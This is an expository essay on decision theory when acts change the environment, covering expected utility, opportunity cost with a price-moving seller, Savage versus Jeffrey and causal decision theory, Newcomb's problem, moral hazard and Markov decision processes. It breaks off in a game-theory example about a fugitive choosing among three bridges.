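# Expected-utility maximisation when actions change the environment

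## What does it mean to choose in a fixed world?

Expected-utility theory is the standard account, in economics and philosophy, of how a rational agent chooses when she is unsure what her choice will bring. It tells her to take the option whose possible results have the highest average utility, weighted by probability. Economists teach a companion rule for allocation problems, which is to take the option with the lowest opportunity cost, meaning the one that displaces the least valuable alternative. Both rules are easy to apply when the agent's surroundings stay fixed while she decides and acts, but often they don't. A large seller's own sales push down the price she hoped to get. Rivals guess a plan and prepare for it, a published forecast changes the behaviour it was about, and in some decisions nobody can say beforehand what the possible results are. Whether expected utility has much to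 offer in such cases depends a good deal on what "fixed" means, and the word covers several different things.

### Acts, states and outcomes

Decision theorists describe a choice with three terms. An *act* is an option open to the agent. A *state* is a way the world may be, in the respects that matter to the choice. An *outcome* is what an act yields in a state. Suppose a farmer has one field and can sow wheat, sow barley or lease the field to a neighbour. The season will be dry or wet, and the farmer gives these states probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Wheat brings in 120 in a dry season and 40 in a wet one. Barley brings in 80 and 90 respectively, and the lease pays 70 whatever the weather.

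*Utility* is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own lights. The *expected utility* of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s) u(a, s)

Here P(s) is the probability of state s, and u(a, s) is the utility of what act a yields in that state. If the farmer cares only about money, wheat comes to 0.6 × 120 + 0.4 × 40 = 88, barley to 84 and the lease to 70, so wheat is narrowly the best choice. P(s) does not depend on a, so the farmer uses the same 0.6 and 0.4 for every crop, because the choice of crop doesn't affect the rain.

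Money is only a stand-in for utility, and the formula needs a utility scale on which distances are meaningful, which a ranking alone doesn't provide. Suppose one prospect gives even chances of outcomes ranked 2 and 4, and another gives even chances of outcomes ranked 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first looks better. But if the numbers only record an order, the 5 could be a 10, and then the averages are 3 and 5. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* shows how to get a proper scale. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok as a holiday, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok's utility is the chance of Cardiff in a lottery between those two cities that she likes exactly as much as Bangkok for certain. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok has utility 3/4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, but changing them preserves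 the relative distances. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok is at 4, still three-quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

The same article sets out the theorem that justifies this procedure. If an agent can compare all the lotteries on offer, never ranks them in a circle, and respects some further principles, then her preferences can be represented as maximising expected utility. A lottery here is a list of prizes with a chance attached to each. The mathematics is the same wherever the chances come from, and whether or not the agent's own choice helped produce them.

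### Opportunity cost

The *opportunity cost* of an option is the value of the best alternative that the agent gives up by taking it. For the farmer's field:

| Use of the field | Expected utility | Best alternative given up | Opportunity cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 88 | Barley | 84 |
| Barley | 84 | Wheat | 88 |
| Lease | 70 | Wheat | 88 |

Wheat has the highest expected utility and also the lowest opportunity cost. The same is true of any strictly best option, because choosing it means giving up only the runner-up, while choosing anything else means giving up the best. A strictly best option is also the only one worth more than its opportunity cost. If several options tie for best, every option on the list has the same opportunity cost, because choosing any of them means giving up something as good as the best. No option is then worth more than its opportunity cost, so the safer rule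 is to choose one worth at least as much as its opportunity cost. This rule selects the options with the highest expected utility whether or not there is a tie.

The proof takes the options and their values as given. Opportunity cost depends on what would have happened under an alternative, such as how much barley would have yielded had the farmer sown it. She can look this up in the table because barley's yield in a wet season is the same whether or not she sows any. When an agent's actions change the value of the alternatives, she can't judge that value from the conditions she sees around her. If she tries, she will get the opportunity cost wrong even if she makes no mistake in her reasoning.

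### Crusoe's dead data

Von Neumann and Morgenstern, who proved the representation theorem, also gave an early and clear account of what a fixed world is. *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) compares Robinson Crusoe with a participant in a market economy. Crusoe, alone on his island, has a given set of goods and wants, and he allots the goods to get as much satisfaction as he can. He controls every variable that affects the result, so his problem is an ordinary one of finding a maximum. It may be laborious if there are many goods, but its difficulties are technical. The market participant also wants the best result he can get, but his result depends partly on what other people do, and they are pursuing results of their own. He is trying to maximise a function while controlling only some of its variables.

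Economists before von Neumann and Morgenstern had complained that Crusoe makes a poor model because real people imitate one another, follow custom and see advertisements. Von Neumann and Morgenstern agreed that such influences matter but doubted that they change the form of the problem. They thought the form depends on the kind of facts the chooser has to consider. Everything Crusoe doesn't control is what they call "dead" data, the unalterable physical background, which reflects nobody's will. A trader faces prices, which come from the actions of other people, who act partly on what they expect of him. Even a thousand more goods would only make Crusoe's calculation longer, but a single trading partner would give him a different kind of problem.

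Crusoe's harvest also depends on the weather, which he does not control. In a footnote, von Neumann and Morgenstern treat weather and similar factors as purely statistical. These factors only appear to vary, because fixed statistical laws govern them, so one can determine the probabilities of the alternatives and work with the mathematical expectation. The farmer choosing between wheat and barley therefore faces the same kind of problem as Crusoe, with a probability distribution added. Later writers call a world *parametric* if its states, constraints and prices do not depend on what the agent chooses, however uncertain they are.

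In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Jon Elster contrasts a parametric environment with a strategic one and with one that changes for outside reasons. He applies the contrast to evolving organisms, whose strategic (or "quasi-strategic") environment consists of other evolving organisms or the effects of their evolution. Changes in climate and geology count as outside changes, provided the organisms have no part in causing them. For people who deliberate, the contrast is between an actor who takes her surroundings as given and one who has to take account of others while they take account of her. Philippe Mongin's critical essay on Elster's work, *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy* (1991), describes how economists draw the corresponding distinctions. A competitive firm "takes" the market price and faces no uncertainty. A farmer faces outside uncertainty if she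 does not know what the weather will be at harvest, and strategic uncertainty if she does not know how much her competitors will supply. The two kinds of uncertainty differ in the source of the unknown quantity, though she may be equally ignorant in both cases.

Elster's proviso about climate doesn't count the change in the atmosphere as an outside change, because the evolution of plants caused it. This case is awkward because the atmosphere depends on what organisms do but doesn't anticipate it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives a simpler example, which separates acting on a passive world from acting on a world that acts in anticipation. Anyone who wants to kick a rock down a hill needs to know its mass, how firmly it sits and how steep the slope is, and none of these depends on the kicker's plans. A person at the top of the same hill may dodge or strike first,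 depending on what he expects the kicker to do next. (The article's fugitive, who must pick one of three bridges while a pursuer waits at another end, is in the same position with more at stake.) The rock is passive, but it still responds to the kick by rolling, and the kicker can rely on the law that connects the kick to the roll.

The word "parametric" is used in two senses. In the wide sense, an environment is parametric if nothing in it tries to anticipate the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts a monopolist with many small customers in this category, although her price depends on how much she sells. In the narrow sense, that dependence is enough to make her environment non-parametric. The narrow sense is more useful for testing expected utility, because an agent can go badly wrong by ignoring her own influence even when she has no opponent.

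### Three conditions

"Parametric" in the narrow sense describes only one way a world can be fixed. The farmer's simple use of the formula depends on three conditions, any one of which can fail while the other two hold.

The states and constraints must not depend on the act, a condition we call *independence*. It applies to the weather and prices, and also to the option set, such as what the agent can afford. The farmer's choice meets this condition as long as her wheat crop is too small to affect the wheat price.

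The options and outcomes must be known. To fill in her table, the farmer needs three uses of the field, two kinds of season and a payoff for each combination. She need not know which season is coming, but she must have thought of everything that belongs in the table. A crop disease that nobody has heard of has no entry at all, not even one with a small probability. This is called *unawareness*, and it can occur even when a person's choices don't change the environment. A prospector who decides to drill into unsampled rock does not change what lies there by deciding, and he may know exactly what he wants money for, but he may still bring up something that was never on his list of outcomes.

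Finally, the chooser's utility function u must stay the same whichever options are open and whichever one she takes. Mongin observes that the economist's language of preferences and feasible options seems to imply that the two are independent. Someone who prefers x to y while z is out of reach should not switch to preferring y merely because z comes within reach. But people do change their tastes to fit their opportunities, as the fox in La Fontaine's fable does when he decides that the grapes he cannot get are too green. On Mongin's reading, the formal theory of rational choice gives determinate results only if either the preferences or the feasible set stays relatively stable. He allows that one can apply the theory afresh each time a person's tastes have shifted, which works for a series of separate choices. This is less help to someone deciding whether to leave the city for a village,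 who knows what the village is like and that ten years there will change what she cares about, because she must decide now which set of tastes to judge by.

### A seller who moves her own price

A small market illustrates what happens when only independence is lost. A seller has 100 units of a material, each worth 7 to her in her own workshop, however many she keeps. She can also sell units in a local market, all at the same price. The price starts at 10 and falls by 0.05 for each unit she sells, so it is 10 − 0.05q when she sells q units. She can know her options and their results, and she values money in a settled way, but the price depends on how much she sells.

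Suppose she treats the price of 10 as fixed, as a *price-taker* does. Each unit would be worth 7 in the workshop, so she sells all 100, expecting to receive 1,000. But selling that many drives the price down to 5, and she receives 500. She would have had 700 if she had used them in the workshop.

Experience doesn't help her if she always relies on the last price she saw. Suppose she receives a fresh stock of 100 units every week, and the price depends only on that week's sales. In the second week she remembers a price of 5, which is less than the 7 a unit is worth to her if she keeps it, so she keeps everything and gets 700. Because she sold nothing, the price returns to 10, and in the third week she sells all her stock again and gets 500. She continues to alternate between 500 and 700, an average of 600, when she could get 700 every week by never selling. Each week she makes the best choice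 for the last price she saw, but that choice moves the price away from the one she relied on.

This stops only when she sells 60 units. The price is then exactly 7, the same as the value of a unit in the workshop, so a seller who takes 7 as given has no reason to change anything. In later theory this is called a *stable point*, a choice that is best given the environment it produces. It is easily upset, because at 59 units the price is 7.05 and she would sell everything, while at 61 it is 6.95 and she would sell nothing. More importantly, it earns her nothing extra. She gets 420 from the market and 280 from the workshop, 700 in all, which is what she would have had by selling no units. Having no reason to change at the going price is therefore very little evidence that she is doing well.

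Now let her count her own effect on the price. With q units sold her total is

q(10 − 0.05q) + 7(100 − q) = 700 + 3q − 0.05q²

and this is greatest at q = 30. The price is then 8.50. She takes 255 at the market, keeps 70 units worth 490, and ends with 745.

| Units sold | Price | Market takings | Value of units kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 0 | 700 | 700 |
| 30 | 8.50 | 255 | 490 | 745 |
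| 60 | 7.00 | 420 | 280 | 700 |
| 100 | 5.00 | 500 | 0 | 500 |

To a price-taker, stopping at 30 looks like a blunder. The market is paying 8.50 for units that are worth 7 at home, and she is keeping 70 of them at home. The explanation is that 7 is no longer the whole opportunity cost of a sale. A thirty-first unit would fetch 8.45. To sell it she gives up the 7 from the workshop and also 0.05 on each of the 30 units she is selling already, another 1.50, so the true cost is 8.50 and the sale loses her 0.05. By the same sum the thirtieth unit fetches 8.50 against a cost of 8.45 and is just worth selling. The rule of opportunity cost and the rule of highest value agree again, as they did for the farmer, once both use figures that include the price change. (Thirty units is, in a term that also belongs to later theory, the *performative optimum*: the best choice with the environment's response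 to each alternative counted in.)

So maximising gave her bad results only while she maximised the wrong function. If she treats the price as the state of the world, her act changes the state, and it is wrong to use a probability P(s) that doesn't depend on the act. She can fix this by treating the whole schedule, 10 − 0.05q, as the state. Her act then leaves the state unchanged, and the fall in price becomes part of the outcome. In general, she needs a *response map*, the rule that gives the possible outcomes of each act, and their probabilities, once the environment has reacted.

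Such a map can include risk as well as feedback, and the calculation is barely longer. Suppose the starting price is 11 on good days and 9 on bad ones, with equal probability, and she must decide how much to bring before finding out which it is. Bringing 30 units then yields a total of 775 or 715. The average is 745, and no other quantity has a higher average.

### When taking the price as given is right

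The seller's mistake was to treat the price as fixed, as a small trader can, when her own sales were large enough to change it substantially. If each unit lowered the price by only 0.0001 and nobody else were selling, the same mistake would be too small to be worth correcting. She would bring all 100 units expecting 1,000, the price would drop from 10 to 9.99, and she would get 999.

The case is less simple with 500 such sellers, each with 100 units. If all of them treat the price of 10 as fixed, they bring 50,000 units and the price is 5 again. If each brings 60 instead, the price is 7 and each ends up with 700. A seller who took account of her own effect on the price, with the others staying at 60, could improve her total by at most 0.09. The price is therefore almost fixed for her, and selling 60 units, which was a costly error for the lone seller, costs her almost nothing. In this sense,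 as von Neumann and Morgenstern put it, participants under free competition face fixed conditions and act like a number of Robinson Crusoes.

They shared the hope that a crowd would be easier to analyse than a handful, as a gas of some 10²⁵ particles is easier than a solar system of nine large bodies. But they did not think that large numbers settle the matter. They regarded the claims then current about free competition as surmises, and worried mainly about coalitions. If the 500 sellers agree to bring 30 units each, the price is 8.50 and each seller has 745. As a group they are again a lone seller and choose the price. Whether a market price counts as a fixed fact therefore depends on how many people are in the market and how they organise themselves.

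Von Neumann and Morgenstern seem too strict when they hold that nobody can describe other people's actions by statistical assumptions, as one describes the weather, because other people follow rational principles of their own. That reason is persuasive for two traders bargaining with each other, but much less so for several hundred customers who see a price and decide whether to buy without thinking about the seller's plans. What they buy at each price may be about as regular as rainfall. The monopolist in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article relies on this regularity, and can treat her task as finding the best combination of price and quantity, as long as no single customer is large enough to have leverage over her.

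### No response, or a known one

Assuming that the world responds to actions in a fixed and known way is much weaker than assuming that it does not respond at all. The farmer can make the stronger assumption about the weather. The lone seller can make only the weaker one, but it is enough for her to settle on 30 units. A world that does not respond is the special case in which the environment's part in the response map is the same for every act.

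The weaker claim is still demanding. A seller who has only seen the prices at 0 and 100 units has to assume that the schedule is a straight line between them or try some quantities in the middle. She can discover the schedule this way if it is fixed, but her problem is harder if the schedule itself changes. Suppose her customers notice that she floods the market every other week, and start waiting to buy until the price is 5. The figure of 0.05 then reflects her past habits and their guesses about what she will do next. If she changes her habits to exploit it, they have reason to change theirs, and her records would only show how they responded to her old habits.

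## Can expected utility handle acts that change the odds?

The seller's acts changed a price, but acts can also change probabilities. A driver who fits better brakes lowers her chance of a crash, and a formula that uses the same chance of a crash for all her options leaves out this benefit. Decision theorists have revised the formula in several ways. The revised versions give the same answer about the brakes but different answers in some stranger cases, and they require more information than the original.

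### Savage's requirement

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes the probabilities in each lottery as given. The statistician Leonard Savage wanted to avoid that assumption. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he defined an act as a function from states to outcomes. Taking an umbrella, for example, maps rain to a dry coat and sunshine to a needless burden. He proved that if a person's preferences among such acts obey his axioms, she chooses as if she were maximising expected utility with a single probability distribution over the states, derived from those preferences.

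Because the same P(s) serves for every act, an act that has a better outcome than another in every state also has the higher expected utility, whatever the probabilities are. Decision theorists call this *dominance*, and it looks hard to dispute. Briggs (2014), in *Lecture 3*, gives a case where it leads a student astray. He has an exam next week and would rather go to a blues festival than study. His utilities are:

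| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Skip | 5 | −5 |
| Study | 3 | −7 |

He puts his chance of passing at 0.6. Skipping then has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × (−5) = 1, and studying has −1. Skipping would rank higher at any other probability too, because going to the festival adds 2 to his utility whether he passes or fails.

The argument fails because studying makes him more likely to pass. Suppose his chance of passing is 0.8 if he studies and 0.2 if he skips. Studying is then worth 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (−7) = 1, and skipping is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−5) = −3. Passing is worth 10 more than failing and the festival is worth 2, so he should study whenever it raises his chance of passing by more than 0.2.

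With these odds, his original 0.6 is the right overall figure if he thinks he is two-thirds likely to study, since 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.2 = 0.6. That figure combines facts about the exam with a guess about whether he will study, and the guess doesn't help him decide whether to.

Savage could object that the student has picked the wrong states, because states have to be independent of acts. But as Briggs points out, Savage's framework has no good way to express this requirement if independence is a matter of probability. Savage assigns probabilities to sets of states, and "I study" is not a set of states, so the chance of passing given that I study has no meaning in the theory. The requirement is instead an instruction to whoever draws up the table, and a student who ignores it can apply the theory correctly and still choose the festival.

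### Two ways to repair the formula

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dropped the requirement in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). He treated acts as propositions like any others, so that an agent can have a probability for a state given an act:

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) u(a, s)

For the student, this gives 1 for studying and −3 for skipping. If the acts don't change the probabilities, P(s | a) equals P(s) and Jeffrey's formula gives the same answer as Savage's.

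When acts change the odds, dominance is no longer safe to use on its own. Jeffrey's best-known illustration concerns a nation that must decide whether to acquire nuclear weapons, knowing that its rival will do the same. In a textbook version, arming is worth −100 if war comes and 0 if peace lasts, while disarming is worth −50 and 50. Disarming therefore dominates, since it is better in both states. But an advocate of deterrence might put the chance of war at 0.1 if the nation arms and 0.8 if it disarms, which makes arming worth −10 and disarming −30. With these utilities, arming is better only if disarming would raise the chance of war by more than 0.5, so someone who doubts that has no reason to accept the conclusion.

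The other repair keeps a single distribution over the states and changes what a state is. In place of "pass" and "fail", the student can use states that specify what each act would bring about:

| State | Probability | Study | Skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass either way | 0.2 | 3 | 5 |
| Pass only by studying | 0.6 | 3 | −5 |
| Pass only by skipping | 0 | −7 | 5 |
| Fail either way | 0.2 | −7 | −5 |

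Studying determines which column he gets but doesn't change which of these rows is true. Skipping no longer dominates, because in the second row he does better by studying. The expected utilities are again 1 and −3.

This is the approach of *causal decision theory*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces several versions of it. Robert Stalnaker proposed using the probability of a conditional, such as "if I were to study, I would pass", and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea. It works well when each such conditional is either true or false. If the act is tossing a coin, however, there may be no fact about how the coin would have landed, and the probabilities of "it would land heads" and "it would land tails" need not add up to one. Brian Skyrms avoided the problem by separating the factors an agent can't influence from those she can, and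 leaving the latter to chance. David Lewis put the theory in terms of *dependency hypotheses*. A dependency hypothesis is a full account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. Writing K for such a hypothesis, the formula is

EU(a) = Σ_K P(K) u(a, K)

where u(a, K) is the value of act a if K is true, and may itself be an average over chances.

A dependency hypothesis is in effect a response map, and an agent can use the formula without knowing which map is correct. Suppose the student thinks the examiner is equally likely to set an easy paper or a hard one. On an easy paper, he would pass with probability 0.9 if he studied and 0.4 if he didn't. On a hard paper, those probabilities would be 0.7 and 0. Studying therefore has an expected utility of 2 if the paper is easy and 0 if it is hard, while skipping has −1 if it is easy and −5 if it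 is hard. The averages are 1 for studying and −3 for skipping, as before. To use this method, the student needs probabilities for the possible maps, and his choice must not affect which paper the examiner sets.

### When an act is only a sign

Jeffrey's formula and the causal one agree about the exam because studying is both a cause of passing and evidence of it. But an event can be evidence of an outcome without causing it. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is some evidence that it will land heads again, though the first toss has no effect on the second. An agent's own act can be evidence in the same way.

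Robert Nozick brought the most famous case to philosophers in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. In Briggs's version, a billionaire hands you a closed box that contains either $1,000,000 or nothing, and offers you another $1,000 in an open box. She has already studied your personality and predicted your choice. If she predicted that you would refuse the $1,000, she put the million in the closed box. Otherwise, she left it empty. Her predictions are correct for 90% of the people who accept the $1,000 and 90% of those who refuse it.

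Taking money as utility, Jeffrey's formula gives 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000 for taking only the closed box and 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000 for taking both, so taking only the closed box ranks higher. But the billionaire has already filled the box or left it empty, and your choice can't change that. If p is your probability that the million is there, the causal formula gives 1,000,000p for the closed box alone and 1,000,000p + 1,000 for both, a $1,000 advantage for taking both at every value of p.

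The case is contrived, but correlations like this aren't rare. In a textbook example, a man at a bar is deciding whether to order a third cocktail. People with addictive personalities are more likely to order one, and they are also more likely to become smokers, which he dreads. If the correlation is strong enough, Jeffrey's formula recommends refusing the drink. But in the example his personality is already settled, so refusing would only deprive him of the drink and of evidence of his personality.

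Defenders of taking one box mainly argue that people who do so end up richer. Causal theorists reply that the billionaire has set up a situation that rewards irrational people, and that even a one-boxer who gets the million would have had $1,000 more by taking both. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they can also accept that a person who expects to meet such a predictor should train herself beforehand to take one box, since the training would affect the prediction. Ellery Eells argues instead that Jeffrey's formula recommends two boxes after all. The agent's beliefs and desires caused both her choice and the prediction. If she already knows them, her choice gives her no further evidence about the box, so the probability of the million is the same for both options. This seems right, but it requires her to know her own inclinations very well before she decides.

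The causal side has the better case about what to do once the box is closed. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, though, because both sides multiply utilities by probabilities and add them up. Briggs writes a neutral formula that covers them all,

EU(a) = Σₒ Pₐ(o) u(o)

where Pₐ(o) is the probability of outcome o if the agent does a, and the dispute is over how to read that "if". On the causal reading, the closed box is as unresponsive to the choice as the weather is to the farmer. Jeffrey's formula gives the same result as it would if the box responded. (The causal reading has a difficulty of its own in stories such as Death in Damascus, where leaning towards an act changes the agent's probabilities for the K's and so changes which act looks best.)

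### Insurance and the painted barn

Economists came to the problem from insurance. A householder with fire insurance may take less care with her stove, so the chance of a fire depends on what she does after buying the policy. Economists call this *moral hazard*. Jacques Drèze began building it into expected utility in the early 1960s.

His approach turns on when people want to learn things. Imagine that a coin toss decides which of two bets a painter holds. On heads she receives 100 if a certain barn has a coat of paint by Friday, and on tails she receives 100 if it hasn't. If the toss takes place on Monday, she can paint the barn or leave it alone, whichever suits her bet, and collect 100 for certain (ignoring the cost of paint). If it takes place on Saturday, her chance of the 100 is one half whatever she has done. A well-known version of expected-utility theory, by Frank Anscombe and Robert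 Aumann, has an axiom on which the timing of the toss should make no difference to her. Drèze, in *Espérance morale avec risque moral*, weakened the axiom so that she may prefer the earlier toss but never the later one. The resulting theory values an act by the best odds she can arrange for it:

V(a) = max over P in Π of Σₛ P(s) u(a, s)

where Π is the set of probability distributions she can bring about. As Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, remarks, Drèze doesn't specify how she brings them about.

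Karni's own model includes the means of influence. The agent may receive some information x, and then chooses both an action a and a bet b. An *effect* θ is whatever resolves the bet, such as a fire or a state of health, and the value of the choice is

Σ_θ P(θ | x, a) u(b(θ), θ) + v(a)

The action changes the chances of the effects and also has a direct benefit or harm, v(a). One of Karni's medical examples separates these elements. A woman can take a genetic test for a mutation that raises her risk of ovarian cancer, and can then decide whether to have her ovaries removed. The operation changes her chance of developing the disease but not whether she carries the mutation.

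The householder fits the same formula. Suppose a fire would cost her 100, the chance of one is 0.1 if she is careless and 0.02 if she is careful, and being careful takes effort she values at 3. Without insurance, her expected utility is −10 if she is careless and −2 − 3 = −5 if she is careful, so she is careful. If a policy covers the whole loss, her expected utility is 0 if she is careless and −3 if she is careful (leaving out the premium, which is the same either way), so she is careless. An insurer who had watched her while she was uninsured and priced the policy on a 0.02 chance of fire would expect to pay out 2 on average, but would pay out 10 on average. Her own problem is an ordinary one with a known response map. The insurer makes the same mistake as the price-taking seller, because it overlooks that selling the policy raises the chance of fire it used to set the price.

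### A catch that changes the next catch

Some acts matter mainly because they affect which choices the agent has later. The standard model for sequences of such acts is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, the acts available in each state, a reward r(s, a) for taking act a in state s, and a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′. A discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The Markov condition, named after the mathematician Andrei Markov, is that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and act, not on earlier history.

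The mathematician Richard Bellman showed how to find the best plan. If V(s) is the most the agent can expect from state s onwards, then

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + δ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

In words, the value of a state is the immediate reward from the best act plus the discounted expected value of the next state. The agent doesn't have to compare whole lifetimes of choices, because V(s′) already accounts for choosing the best act in every later state.

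A village has sole rights to fish a bay. While the stock is full, a light catch earns 6 and leaves it full. A heavy catch earns 10 but depletes the stock for good, and a depleted bay earns 2 in every later period. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, a depleted bay is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, so a heavy catch now is worth 10 + 0.9 × 20 = 28. A light catch in every period is worth 6/(1 − 0.9) = 60. The heavy catch gains 4 today but gives up 0.9 × (60 − 20) = 36 in future earnings. A village that assumed its catch did not affect the stock would count only the gain of 4, and would expect to earn 10 in every period, worth 100.

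Which plan is better depends on how patient the village is. At a discount factor of 0.5 the two plans are equally good, and below that the heavy catch is better. The same calculation works when depletion is uncertain. If a heavy catch depletes the bay with probability d and otherwise leaves it full, at δ = 0.9 it is worth taking only when d is below 1/9.

"State" means something different here than it does for Savage. His states don't depend on what the agent does, whereas the stock of fish is a state because fishing changes it. The transition rule stays fixed, which is enough for Bellman's equation. If the bay recovers more slowly after several years of heavy fishing in a row, "full" and "depleted" don't describe the state in enough detail, but the village can fix the model by including the number of heavy years in the state. It can't keep adding history indefinitely, because once the state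 includes the bay's entire history, no state ever recurs, and past catches provide no direct record of what follows from the present one.

### What the repairs cost

When each state specifies the result of every act, the number of states grows quickly with the number of acts. If there are n acts with m possible outcomes each, there are m to the power n states. Schipper (2016), in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, gives an example with two acts and two outcomes. Someone can own a firm or not, and can end up with $100 or nothing, so there are four states: $100 either way, $100 only with the firm, $100 only without it, and nothing either way. With ten acts and ten possible outcomes for each, there are ten billion states.

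Somebody who only wants to choose an act doesn't need that many numbers. To calculate an act's expected utility, she needs only the probability of each outcome under that act, and it doesn't matter how the results of different acts are correlated. The student could give his four states probabilities of 0.16, 0.64, 0.04 and 0.16 instead of 0.2, 0.6, 0 and 0.2. His chance of passing would still be 0.8 if he studied and 0.2 if he didn't, so the expected utilities would still be 1 and −3. For the ten-by-ten problem she needs ten distributions, each with nine free numbers. That makes ninety numbers to estimate, which is a lot but far fewer than ten billion.

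The larger count matters for Savage's theorem, which needs preferences over a very rich set of acts in order to derive probabilities from them. In the usual presentation, this set includes every function from states to outcomes. Schipper's four states and two outcomes allow 16 such functions, but only four are coherent, meaning that each state's outcome is one that some available action would produce there. One of the incoherent functions pays $100 even when the state is "nothing either way". The theorem requires a person to rank this function, although it is hard to know what she would be choosing if offered it.

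One problem concerns *constant acts*, which have the same outcome in every state. Savage uses them to compare outcomes apart from the circumstances in which they arise. In Schipper's full set of states, every constant act is incoherent, since for any outcome there is a state in which no action produces it. The problem also appears in Savage's own example of a man finishing an omelette, which Gaifman and Liu discuss in *Context-dependent Utilities*. Five good eggs are in the bowl and the sixth may be rotten. Since a six-egg omelette is one possible outcome, there has to be a constant act that yields a good six-egg omelette even when the sixth egg is rotten.

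Gaifman and Liu show that, for problems with finitely many events, acts and outcomes, the theorem needs only two constant acts, provided the agent prefers one to the other. This removes the need for the miraculous omelette, because the two constant acts can have outcomes that don't depend on the egg. It doesn't fully solve the problem for states that specify every act's result, where even two constant acts are incoherent. Schipper considers leaving out the troublesome states or acts, or tolerating the incoherence, and finds that each option limits what we can infer about beliefs from choices.

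Jeffrey's theory avoids most of this. Its agent ranks propositions, and Jeffrey need not ask her to rank a combination of circumstances that she thinks impossible. But when utilities have an upper or lower bound, her preferences no longer determine a single probability distribution. Briggs gives the example of a noise at the door. It may be the mail carrier with a bill or a letter, or it may be a bill collector or a friend in person. The same preferences fit two quite different sets of numbers:

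| | Bill | Letter | Collector | Friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, first version | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Utility, first version | −4 | 4 | −8 | 10 |
| Probability, second version | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Utility, second version | −5.25 | 3.5 | −14 | 7 |

The collector is more likely than the friend in one version and less likely in the other. We can't tell from the listener's preferences which version she believes.

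### What an observer can't see

Savage's theorem delivers exactly one distribution, but it does so by assuming that an outcome has the same utility in every state, which choices alone can't confirm. The farmer's choices fit a 0.6 chance of a dry season, but they fit a 0.5 chance equally well if every dry-season utility is multiplied by 1.2 and every wet-season utility by 0.8. Wheat's expected utility is still 0.5 × 144 + 0.5 × 32 = 88.

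In *Expected Utility in 3D*, Baccelli (2021) extends the point to acts that change the odds. Suppose one act pays 49, 25 or 1 in three states, and another pays 2, 2 or 32. An agent regards the first as being as good as 25 for certain, and the second as being as good as 8 for certain. The simplest explanation is that she values money at face value and gives the states probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5 whatever she does. But she might instead think that the first act changes the probabilities to 12/35, 17/35 and 6/35, while her utility becomes the square root of the money. Her expected utility is then 5, the square root of 25. She might also think that the second act changes the probabilities to 0, 1/2 and 1/2, while her utility becomes the base-2 logarithm of the money. Her expected utility is then 3, the base-2 logarithm of 8.

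Baccelli interprets the altered utility as the disutility of the effort that improves the odds. In this construction, the disutility exactly cancels the improvement, so an agent who believes she can influence events behaves just like one who believes she can't. If her acts changed only the probabilities and effort had no disutility, her choices would in general violate Savage's axioms, and an observer might notice. An agent who obeys the axioms may therefore still believe that her acts influence the states. Baccelli (2019) had already argued in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* that moral hazard and Savage's framework need not be incompatible from an observer's point of view.

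This matters to people who must infer the agent's beliefs from her behaviour, but not to the agent herself, who can ask what she believes and then calculate. Grant and Karni (2002), in *Why Does it Matter that Beliefs and Valuations be Correctly Represented?*, analyse an employer who attributes the standard theory's probabilities and utilities to an employee whose real ones are different. The employer can then write an incentive contract that leads the employee to act against the employer's interests.

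In Karni's theory, an observer can work out a unique set of probabilities for each action if the agent's preferences meet the theory's axioms and the observer knows which action and which bet she would choose after every possible piece of information. *Subjective Expected Utility Theory without States of the World* (Karni 2005), an earlier version, derives unique action-dependent probabilities without using states. An insurer rarely knows this much about a householder's choices. He sees which policy she buys and whether her house burns down, but he usually can't see how carefully she watches the stove.

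## What changes when other people anticipate the choice?

An insurer has to guess how careful a householder will be, but the householder can ignore that guess, because the chance of a fire in her house depends on her care, not on what the insurer expects. Choosing well is harder when each side's best act depends on what the other side expects. The fugitive mentioned earlier, who must pick one of three bridges, faces this difficulty in a problem small enough to solve completely.

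### Three bridges

A fugitive must cross one of three bridges. The first is safe. Rocks fall on the second, and he would get across it with probability 0.9. Cobras live on the third, and he would get across it with probability 0.8. If nobody were after him, he should take the safe bridge. But a pursuer with a gun waits on the far bank. She can watch only one bridge, and she will shoot him if he crosses there. He cares only about surviving, and she cares only that he dies, whether or not she kills him.

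Suppose the fugitive reasons that one bridge is the best. The pursuer is as clever and well informed as he is, so she can follow the same reasoning and wait there. His chance of surviving at that bridge is then 0, while either of the others would give him at least 0.8, so it wasn't the best. If he switches to the rocks because she expects him at the safe bridge, she can foresee that too.

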